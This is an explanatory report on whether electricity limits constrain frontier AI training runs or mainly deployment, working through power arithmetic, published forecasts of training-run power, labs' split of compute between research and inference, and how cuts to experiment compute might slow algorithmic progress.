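# Whether electricity limits constrain frontier AI training or mainly deployment

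## The two claims, and what it means for power to be the limit

Modern AI systems, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on specialized chips that use a lot of electricity. In many places, developers can now get the chips sooner than the electricity to run them. Some people who study the industry think this shortage slows the development of the most advanced systems. Others think the few companies that train those systems will find enough power, and that the shortage instead limits how many people can use AI and how soon.

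### Power, energy and the AI data center

Power is the rate at which a machine draws electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so drawing 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Annual statistics usually count energy. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm Gartner expects the world's data centers to use 565 TWh in 2026, an average draw of about 64 GW, and AI servers to account for 31% of the total. But whether a particular data center can open depends on power, because a grid connection or a gas turbine has a maximum rate of delivery, and electricity a site left unused in April does not help it run more chips in July.

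An AI data center is a building or campus that houses racks of servers containing AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). The GPUs use only about 40% of the site's power, according to *AI energy use* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and power losses. Companies therefore quote a site's size in two ways. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, while total facility power also includes cooling and losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default ratio of facility power to IT power of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so two correct figures for the same site can differ by about 40%.

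Power caps computing capacity ("compute") because a chip at full load draws a roughly fixed amount. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the most that a site can do is

maximum compute (FLOP) = IT power (watts) × chip efficiency (FLOP per second per watt) × time (seconds).

The amount of compute that a fixed supply of power can run depends on the generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allots about 1,450 watts of IT power to each H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, including its share of the server and network. A site with 100 MW of IT power can therefore run at most about 69,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has about 2.5 times the peak speed, so the same site filled with GB200s has the same peak speed as about 121,000 H100s.

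### What labs do with compute, and how much they have

Frontier labs are the few developers that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The final training run is the computation that produces a released model. It includes the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model practices tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that recent final runs take around 10^26 FLOP, and that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. R&D compute includes both this work and the final runs. Inference means running a trained model, for customers or for the lab's own staff. Deployment means serving outside users, which requires inference capacity.

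The meaning of "training" thus varies. Someone who argues that power does not hold back training may mean only the final run, which is the smaller part of R&D compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference.

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their maximum rated draw, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the facility. The result measures capacity, and actual consumption was lower because some chips were probably not yet in service and the others do not all run at full load.

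OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have published its own yearly figures for compute. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, which Epoch AI reads as year-end figures. Compute roughly tripled each year, and 1.9 GW would supply about 1.5 million average American homes. The OpenAI figures are most likely IT power, whereas the world total of 30 GW is facility power, so dividing 1.9 by 30 to get a 6% share would not compare like with like. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts working chips instead, and estimates a share of 10% to 15% for OpenAI and less than half for the five best-equipped labs together. Because most AI compute was held outside these labs, a lab with enough money could in principle keep growing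 for a while even if the world total did not.

### The frontier claim and the deployment claim

The frontier claim is that an electricity shortage makes the most capable AI systems arrive later, or turn out weaker, than they would if labs could get power as readily as they get chips. The deployment claim is that frontier labs will secure enough power for training by paying more, splitting runs across sites or building abroad. On this view, the shortage mainly reduces the capacity to serve users and slows the spread of AI through the economy.

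Maryam Cope makes the frontier claim without qualification in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". Its most striking evidence comes from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest chips, which told investors in 2024 that "energy use could set a ceiling on training capability". ASML was describing what could happen if the industry fails to deal with cost and power, and it was arguing for faster progress in chipmaking, which is its own business. The remark shows that a well-placed supplier took the risk seriously, but not that any lab had hit the ceiling.

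Horton (2026), who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, makes a more guarded version of the claim in *AI is going to run out of power*. Horton argues that AI companies must invest far more in energy infrastructure now if they want to keep scaling into the 2030s. Without that investment, or a deliberate decision to slow down, the scaling of American models will slow "without anyone deciding it should".

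Other statements that people cite for the frontier claim are about a slightly different problem, the delay in getting power to data centers in general. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, quotes a Goldman Sachs banker who called power "probably the forever bottleneck". The median American project does take about five years from applying for a grid connection to commercial operation. But the bank is worried about late construction and late returns for investors, and data centers as a whole can run late without delaying the best model. The headline of Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* states the popular view most boldly, while the academics interviewed in the article are more careful. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School says the shortage is of reliable capacity at the right place and time, not of energy overall. Gillett (2026), in *What's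 really slowing down the AI buildout*, makes the same diagnosis for the United States, which has the electricity but struggles to bring it to the site. On this view the constraint is speed, or "time to power", which is how long a site waits between the decision to build and the arrival of electricity.

The deployment claim combines two propositions, that training will get its power and that users will bear the shortage, and it is possible to believe one without the other. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) defends only the first. It argues that chips cost around ten times as much as the power to run them, so a company willing to buy the chips will also pay a premium for electricity, and power will probably add "months — but not years" to construction. Epoch AI expects the American buildout as a whole to get its power, and it thinks new supply will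 be especially easy to secure for smaller data centers, which suit inference or decentralized training (one training run shared by several sites). If that is right, a shortage of large connections could affect customers less than it affects a lab that wants one enormous site.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closer to holding the whole claim. In March 2026, Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that powering American data centers is hard but solvable, and that chips are the biggest bottleneck. In a later interview on the podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel described labs moving compute from inference to research, and predicted that state bans on data centers would slow progress "at least in the external sense" while the models inside the labs kept improving. Patel was discussing regulation and,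 partly, the labs' own decisions to hold back models. The reasoning applies to electricity only to the extent that a missing grid connection has the same effect as a building ban, which is less capacity at a higher price.

Friar says OpenAI believes that more compute from 2023 to 2025 would have brought faster adoption and more revenue, which is relevant to deployment. But a finance chief has reasons to tell investors that demand exceeds supply, and Friar attributes the shortfall to compute in general, not to power specifically.

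### Four meanings of "power constrains AI"

People who say that power constrains AI may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest meaning is a higher cost. In the March interview, Patel gives the example of an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour to run, which would rise to $1.50 if the price of power doubled. A lab on a fixed budget would then buy about 7% fewer chip-hours, and a lab with money to spare would hardly notice. The next is a delay of months, which is the most that Epoch AI concedes. Horton warns of a lower growth rate, with capacity still rising but more slowly every year. The strongest meaning is a hard ceiling that capacity cannot pass. *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026) presents a Gartner report in these terms, with 2030 as the date. Gartner also forecasts that AI servers will rise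 to almost half of all data center energy consumption by that year, so any halt would follow several years of steep growth.

The figures below illustrate how far apart these outcomes are, but they are not a forecast. They assume a lab that starts with OpenAI's 1.9 GW and would keep tripling it every year if power were unlimited.

| Effect of the power shortage | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
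|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost, which the lab pays in full | 5.7 GW | 17.1 GW | 51.3 GW |
| One standstill of six months, then tripling again | 3.3 GW | 9.9 GW | 29.6 GW |
| Lower growth: doubling every year | 3.8 GW | 7.6 GW | 15.2 GW |
| Hard ceiling at 10 GW | 5.7 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |

After one year, the lab with a temporary delay looks worse off than the lab whose growth has permanently slowed. At the end of the second year, it is nearly impossible to distinguish from the lab that has hit a ceiling. By the third year, it has almost twice as much power as the lab with slower growth. One bad year for data center construction could therefore reflect either a mild or a severe constraint, and it takes several years of data to tell which.

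Long waits are ambiguous for the same reason. A five-year queue badly hurts a company that only discovers today that it needs more power. But if the company had applied five years ago, or if the queue stays at five years and everyone plans around it, capacity can still grow as fast as before. Growth slows when the queue keeps lengthening or when only a limited amount of new supply can arrive each year. Compute can also grow somewhat under a fixed power limit. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a lab stuck at 10 GW could still add compute by replacing old chips.

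### The 10% test

An input is the binding constraint if a little more of it would raise output, while more of the other inputs would not. To test whether power is the constraint, we can ask what would change if a lab got 10% more power tomorrow and nothing else.

Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, each have 100 MW of IT power in finished halls. Alder's racks are full, and several thousand more H100s sit in a warehouse because it has no power for them. Another 10 MW would let Alder switch on about 6,900 of them, raising its compute by 10%, but more chips would add no compute. Birch's chips use just 80 MW, and its next delivery is four months away. Another 10 MW would not increase Birch's compute, but 10% more chips would immediately raise it by 10%. Alder is therefore limited by power and Birch by chips, although both might publicly describe the problem as "infrastructure".

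To distinguish limits on training from limits on deployment, the test needs a second step, tracking how Alder uses the extra compute. If Alder gives its 6,900 chips to customers who had been running into usage limits, the power shortage was holding back deployment. If the chips go to researchers with a backlog of experiments, it was holding back R&D, and the next model may come sooner. Alder might well do some of both. The final training run could stay the same, because the team had already fixed its size or because the new chips are not in the building used for the run.

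The word "tomorrow" weakens the test. Friar writes that labs commit to compute years in advance, and a lab that plans well will order only as many chips as it expects to be able to power. If that lab got 10% more power overnight, nothing would change, as at Birch, even if it had ordered so few chips because it feared a power shortage. A better test for such a lab is whether it would order more chips today if a utility promised it 10% more power for 2028, and whether chipmakers could deliver them.

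Under this test, power can limit both training and deployment, or neither, as at Birch. In March 2024, *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) described a shortage of data center capacity that affected both. It affected training because the GPUs generally had to be close together for fast networking, and inference because whole regions had too little total capacity. People still disagree about how much a shortage affects each activity and which is cut back first. Training tends to be more exposed to local limits, since one very large block of power is harder to find than many small ones, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs could need 4 to 16 GW by 2030 if past trends hold. But a lab that runs short may protect training by moving chips from its customers to its researchers.

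## How much power one frontier training run needs

A final training run takes a certain amount of computation, and the developer wants the result by a certain date. Together these determine how fast the chips have to work, and the speed determines the power. Rearranging the earlier formula for maximum compute, and allowing for chips that do not work at full speed, gives

power (watts) = training compute (FLOP) ÷ (chip efficiency (FLOP per joule) × utilization × duration (seconds)).

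A watt is one joule per second, so "FLOP per joule" means the same as "FLOP per second per watt". Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed used for the model's own arithmetic. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

### From FLOP to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* provides figures for estimating the computing speed of a hypothetical 10 GW training run. One rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, the GB200 NVL72, draws 132 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 10% for computing equipment outside the servers and multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and losses, for a facility total of about 196 kilowatts per rack. The rack's peak speed is 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Dividing peak speed by facility power gives about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. A 10 GW supply would run about 51,000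 racks, with a combined peak of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second.

Suppose a lab wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips must deliver an average of 1.16 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second. At 30% utilization, the lab needs chips with a combined peak of 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. That takes 107 racks, or about 7,700 GPUs, which need 21 MW.

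This is not much power for a frontier lab, about 1% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. The cluster that trained GPT-4 drew almost exactly the same amount in early 2023, 22 MW according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). Training GPT-4 took roughly a fifth as much computation, so better chips and number formats have since offset most of the increase.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes the base case only as described.

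| Assumptions | Power for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Base case: GB200 racks, 8-bit numbers, 30% utilization, 100 days | 21 MW |
| H100 chips | 34 MW |
| 16-bit numbers | 42 MW |
| 10% utilization | 63 MW |
| 30 days | 70 MW |
| H100 chips, 10% utilization and 30 days together | 340 MW |

The H100 row uses EPRI's estimate that Nvidia's B200, the GPU inside the GB200, does 62% more arithmetic per joule than the H100. In theory, chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, though EPRI doubts that labs get the full doubling in practice. Two runs with the same FLOP count can therefore differ in power by up to a factor of two depending on the number format, which published FLOP counts often leave out.

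Ten percent utilization is a pessimistic assumption for ordinary training. Epoch AI has seen values between 17% and 55%, and estimates around 34% for GPT-4. But in reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time writing practice answers one word fragment at a time, which can leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Finishing the run in 30 days instead of 100 takes the same energy, about 50 gigawatt-hours, but more than three times the power.

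Grok 3, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI released in early 2025, provides a rough check on the formula. xAI trained it with about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, using at least 100,000 H100s at a site in Memphis with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. For that many FLOP on H100s, the formula gives 136 MW, assuming 8-bit numbers and base-case values for everything else. With 16-bit numbers, xAI would have needed a utilization of about 54%, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence, because analysts usually estimate undisclosed FLOP counts from the size of the cluster.

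For many models, the FLOP count is the least certain input to a power estimate. Epoch AI guesses that training Google's Gemini 2.5 took between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so its estimate of the cluster's power ranges from 20 to 200 MW, with a central value of 40 MW.

### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, wrote *Scaling Intelligence* with Epoch AI in August 2025 to tell utilities how large these loads might become. The largest runs then drew 100 to 150 MW, and the power of the leading runs had grown by a factor of 2.2 a year since 2018. EPRI projected that a single run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's projection of 4 to 16 GW for 2030 comes from the same study.

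The forecast follows from the same formula, with growth rates in place of amounts:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth).

With compute growing 4.5 times a year, chips becoming 40% more energy-efficient and runs lengthening by 15%, the power needed for the largest run grows about 2.8 times a year (4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15)). EPRI's illustration from past trends gives about 2.3 times a year (4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26)), close to the growth it observed directly.

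The compute term has the longest record. Training compute for frontier models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9, and it kept that pace while the industry changed its methods several times. For efficiency growth, EPRI used 33% a year, the average of 26% from a broad set of 47 GPUs and 40% from nine widely used AI chips. Its faster case uses 52%, which adds one more doubling over five years from the move to 8-bit numbers.

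In their forecast, EPRI and Epoch AI assume that training runs will lengthen by 10% to 20% a year, more slowly than in the past. Runs of frontier models had been lengthening by around 50% a year, and those of a wider group of notable models by 26%. Many now last more than 100 days. They chose a lower rate because five more years at 50% would turn a 100-day run into one of more than two years, and the lab would finish with a model built on outdated methods. Even 26% growth would bring it to 318 days. When runs cannot get much longer, labs need bigger clusters to do the same work, so power needs could grow faster than in the past, by up to 2.9 times a year.

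The top of the 2030 range is four times the bottom because small differences in annual growth compound. Over five years, growth of 2.2 times a year multiplies power by about 52, while growth of 2.9 times multiplies it by about 205.

Epoch AI regards run duration as the main reason power demand might exceed the historical trend. The calculation is more sensitive to compute growth, though, which is also the least certain term. If runs stopped getting longer, power would grow by a factor of 3.2 a year, and if they kept lengthening by 50% a year, it would grow by a factor of 2.1. But if compute growth slowed to a doubling each year, power would rise by only 24% a year, and if the largest run's compute stopped growing, its power would fall by 38% a year. Compute has kept growing 4 to 5 times a year because labs found it worth paying for, and no physical law keeps it at that rate. EPRI says the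 pace must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s. The Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion, and a few more years on the trend would bring the cost of a single cluster to hundreds of billions.

The terms also depend on each other, as EPRI acknowledges. A lab that cannot extend its run might build a larger cluster or settle for a smaller run. Better chips save power only if the lab does not use them to do more computation, and a lab short of power almost certainly would. With no new power, chips improving by 40% a year and runs lengthening by 15% a year would still let the largest run grow by about 60% a year, far below the historical rate.

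The study describes how much power labs would want for one training run if the trends held, but it does not examine in detail whether that much electricity would be available.

Two other well-known forecasts were higher. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years and need 100 GW by 2030, about a fifth of what American power plants generate on average. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), published a month before the EPRI study, anticipated that a single run would need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of American companies training at that scale, frontier training alone would need 20 to 25 GW by 2028.

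| Year | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Anthropic, July 2025 | EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW | | |
| 2027 | | 2 GW | |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 5 GW | 1–2 GW |
| 2030 | 100 GW | | 4–16 GW |

Anthropic's numbers appeared in a policy paper in which it asked the US government for faster permits and grid connections, and it assumed that the country "unlocks its energy sector's potential". They are best read as what one frontier lab hoped to build, but they still show what it thought it might need. With Epoch AI's inputs, 2 GW for 100 days would yield almost 10^28 FLOP, about 25 times the compute of Grok 3.

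### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Frontier labs usually keep their training compute secret, so all these forecasts start from outside estimates. Anthropic released some actual data on December 4, 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of these models had set new records for capability. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, meaning better ways of designing and training models that get more capability out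 of each FLOP.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the total includes everything after pretraining. So the 21 MW in the base case is a fair order of magnitude for the whole of such a run, although a long stage of reinforcement learning at low utilization would push it up.

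Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence than any outsider's estimate, but it also supports a policy Anthropic favors. California's SB 53 and other laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has argued for 10^25 instead, and a report that capable models fall under the old threshold helps that case. On the other hand, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes McCandlish as saying that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers and that publishing the data hurts it competitively. Neither would be a reason to understate the numbers.

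The more serious difficulty is the word "most". Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI training compute, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the statement is compatible with higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov takes the statement to mean that some earlier Opus models were under 10^26, and has lowered an earlier estimate for that family from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000.

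Nesov also revised a guess about Anthropic's next and larger model, whose pretraining the company has put off until January 2027. The guess went from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit numbers to about 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit numbers. On GB200 racks, at 30% utilization and over 100 days, that would reduce the power from about 1.3 GW to 630 MW. The power falls by only half, although the FLOP count falls by three quarters, because the number format changed. The lower figure is still 30 times the base case and several times the power of the Grok 3 site, but only about a third of the 2 GW that Anthropic had foreseen for a run in 2027. Chips newer than the GB200 would reduce it further. All of this is one well-informed outsider's inference, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

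The statement also covers only models that Anthropic has released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If any 2026 model needed an unusually large training run, the November model is a likely candidate.

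### Whether single runs still drive the demand for power

EPRI expected training runs to keep growing because larger runs had consistently produced better models. But the models of 2026 suggest that a lab can stay at the frontier without matching the largest run or the power it needs. Most of that year's Claude models took less than a quarter of the compute of Grok 3, a model from February 2025. OpenAI's earlier models follow a similar pattern. GPT-4.5 was a much larger pretraining effort than its predecessors and had a better pretraining loss than o3, a model with heavy reinforcement learning. But GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's index, and o3 scores 149.

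According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. Under that assumption, and with chips improving by 40% a year, today's 21 MW run would need between 5 and 6 MW in 2030. The low end of the EPRI and Epoch AI forecast is about 700 times higher. One of these estimates must be badly wrong about what the frontier requires, though each could be right about different labs.

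There are good reasons to accept Kaplan's argument only in part. EPRI cites an estimate that over the previous decade algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, yet the compute used in frontier runs quadrupled annually over the same period. Better algorithms let a lab train the same model with less compute or get more out of a large run, and labs have mostly chosen the large run. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that it could match a leading American open model with about a tenth of the compute, on around 3 MW. The biggest American cloud companies responded by raising their AI investment.

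Some algorithmic gains may also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which an innovation saves only a tenth of the effort at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many innovations behave like this, part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from the growth in compute, and a lab that stopped increasing the size of its runs would gain less from new ideas than expected. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of recent progress to algorithms, which leaves 20% to 40% for compute and data.

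Algorithmic progress seems to have weakened the link between capability and the size of a run, but not eliminated it. Growth of 2.2 times a year implies that the largest run would need 220 to 330 MW in 2026. Most Claude models probably needed far less, and a Fable model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure Nesov uses for illustration, would need about 126 MW on GB200s with 16-bit numbers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, who have not published comparable totals, so one of them may well be on the trend line. A 4 GW run in 2030 remains possible if some lab decides it is worth the money. The upper half of the range and Aschenbrenner's figures now look unlikely.

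A power shortage is an unlikely reason for Anthropic's small training runs. Small runs alone don't rule out a shortage, because a lab that cannot get power would also train smaller models and promote its algorithms. But a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $65 million with 8-bit numbers and $130 million with 16-bit ones, at the $1.40 an hour it costs to run an H100 in Dylan Patel's example. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company with that much capacity did not keep its runs under 10^26 FLOP for lack of 21 MW. It may have preferred models that are cheaper to serve, or had better uses for the chips.

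Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the power of the record site grows about 2.3 times a year, close to what EPRI projected for the largest run. Most runs at one leading lab, however, need only a small fraction of such a site. Anthropic's spending on compute has still been growing fourfold a year, and most of it pays for serving customers and for research outside the final runs.

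## Beyond the final run: the power used by experiments and research

Before a final training run, researchers try new designs on small models, compare data sources, train medium-sized models to check that an idea still works at a larger scale, and sometimes abandon a big run halfway. This work needs the same kinds of chips and electricity as the final run, and there is far more of it. The argument that frontier labs can find enough power for training therefore looks weaker if "training" includes this work than if it means only the final run.

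### Where the compute goes

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most of this paid for R&D, and that the final runs of the models OpenAI released cost less than $1 billion. Ostrovsky estimates that final runs made up less than 25% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The final-run costs are estimates, but the R&D totals for the two Chinese companies are fairly firm, because both had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Both are far smaller than OpenAI, so heavy spending on experiments is evidently not limited to rich labs.

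Epoch AI also compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with what they spent on inference.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai's share is high mostly because it sold so little, with revenue of $27 million in those six months. The Anthropic row is the least certain. It comes from news reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI worked out the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, treating the other 60% of revenue as the cost of inference.

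Anthropic published better figures in October 2026, in its prospectus for selling shares. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the compute spending went to R&D and, by Anthropic's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. That means roughly $4.5 billion or more for R&D in six months, more than in all of 2025, and under $3 billion for serving customers. Revenue was running at about seven times the 2025 rate, yet the share of compute used to serve customers had fallen from around 40% to less than 33%.

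A prospectus is stronger evidence than a leaked projection, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. Still, the split is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company has some reason to classify more compute as research, since research spending does not reduce its gross margin, which investors watch closely.

In 2025 Epoch AI gave a simpler estimate, that labs divide their compute roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. Anthropic's figures fit this fairly well, with about two-thirds of compute going to development and one-third to customers. OpenAI's fit less well, since Epoch AI splits its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. An equal three-way split would also make training half of R&D, twice the highest share that Ostrovsky gives for final runs. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if "training" in the three-way split includes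 large runs that never led to a released model.

These shares imply a rough amount of power. At $1.40 an hour for an H100, $4.5 billion pays for about 730,000 H100s running around the clock for six months, which would draw about 1.1 GW of IT power. That figure could easily be off by a third, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and pays its own prices. Half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW is about 0.95 GW. It still seems safe to say that each company's R&D draws something like a gigawatt. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s takes 34 MW, a few percent of that.

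A final run can use a small share of a lab's compute for the year and still take up most of its capacity while it lasts. If a lab spent a quarter of its annual R&D compute on a single 100-day run, that run would take up 91% of its R&D capacity during that time, and experiments would have to wait. In practice, labs release several models a year, so the load is more even. But if a lab commits to one very large run, a power limit will restrict its experiments first.

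### Research that runs like inference

Much of this R&D work is more like inference than like the early stages of training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to each practice problem before learning from them. Generating these answers is ordinary inference, except that they don't go to customers.

When a model trains on answers it writes itself, a rough calculation shows that writing them can take more chip time than learning from them. Models write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By a common rule of thumb, writing one token takes about 2 FLOP (arithmetic operations) for each parameter the model uses, and learning from that token takes about 6. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Writing is then a quarter of the arithmetic, but chips are much less efficient at it. If they reach 10% utilization when writing and 30% when learning,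 each activity takes half of the chip time. If the lab also discards half of the answers, for example because the problem was so easy that every attempt succeeded, writing takes two-thirds.

Synthetic data raises the share. A lab has an existing model write textbooks, worked solutions or conversations, then trains another model on them. Generating this text is inference, and so is the lab staff's use of AI agents to write code or run experiments.

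Pretraining needs tens of thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas copies of a model that write practice answers can work independently. A remote site only has to receive the updated model from time to time and send its answers back. Labs can therefore do a good part of their R&D in the smaller, scattered data centers that are also suitable for serving customers. As a result, a shortage of very large grid connections harms research less. But research and customers then compete for the same chips, so a shortage of total power affects both.

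### What a shortage of research compute would cost

Electricity limits could hold back frontier models even if every final training run gets all the power it needs. Better models come largely from better algorithms, which researchers find by running experiments, and experiments take up most of R&D compute. If a lab gets less power than it wants, it runs fewer experiments, finds improvements later, and starts its next final run with a weaker training recipe, so the resulting model could be worse than it would have been.

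How much worse depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. Economists call this an elasticity: if a 1% change in an input changes the output by about 0.45%, the elasticity is 0.45. That number comes from the appendix of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by an AI safety organization that is mainly about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff. The formula, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood devised, is

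speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45,

where labor means how fast the staff effectively work, including any help from AI. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a power shortage leaves a lab with 20% less compute for experiments and the same staff. Since 0.8^0.45 is about 0.90, algorithmic progress becomes about 10% slower. The slowdown is less than 20% because researchers drop the least promising experiments, shrink the others and think harder about each.

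Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If the training runs keep growing as before, overall AI progress slows by about 6%, so a year's worth of improvement takes three and a half weeks longer. The table repeats the calculation with exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, which Greenblatt also considers plausible.

| Exponent on compute | Algorithmic progress with 20% less experiment compute | All AI progress with 20% less | All AI progress with 50% less |
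|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% slower | 4% slower | 13% slower |
| 0.45 | 10% slower | 6% slower | 18% slower |
| 0.7 | 14% slower | 10% slower | 26% slower |

If a lab protects its final runs from a cut in compute, its experiments lose more. For example, if final runs take a quarter of R&D compute and total R&D compute falls by 20%, experiments lose 27% of theirs. If the rate of algorithmic progress scales with experiment compute to the power of 0.45, algorithmic progress then slows by 13% and AI progress as a whole by about 9%.

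### How far to trust the 0.45

Greenblatt's 0.45 is an informed guess, not an estimate from data, and Greenblatt warns that other plausible values would make a big difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar formula in which labor and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives an exponent of around 0.5. This is weak support for Greenblatt's figure, because Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modeling.

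Company spending offers a rough check on the 0.45 exponent. Under a formula of this kind, a company that wants the most progress for its money divides its budget in proportion to the exponents. In Epoch AI's figures, R&D compute makes up 59% of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at Anthropic, 72% at Z.ai and 75% at MiniMax. Subtracting a quarter of the compute for final runs lowers the range to between 51% and 69%. With an exponent in that range, losing 20% of experiment compute would slow algorithmic progress by 11% to 14%. However, the staff figures include people who do no research, and Anthropic's figure also includes other expenses. A lab that cannot buy as much compute as it wants would also spend less on it than the formula assumes. All of these errors make the exponent look smaller than it is, so 0.45 may well be too low.

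The form of Greenblatt's formula matters as much as the numbers in it. The formula lets labor and compute replace each other fairly easily. If they cannot, because an untested idea is worthless however many people have worked on it, then losing compute slows a lab that is already short of it more than the formula implies. But Greenblatt also assumes that doubling both labor and compute doubles the speed of progress. By the same logic, cutting both by 20% would slow progress by 20%, so cutting compute alone by 20% cannot slow it by more than that.

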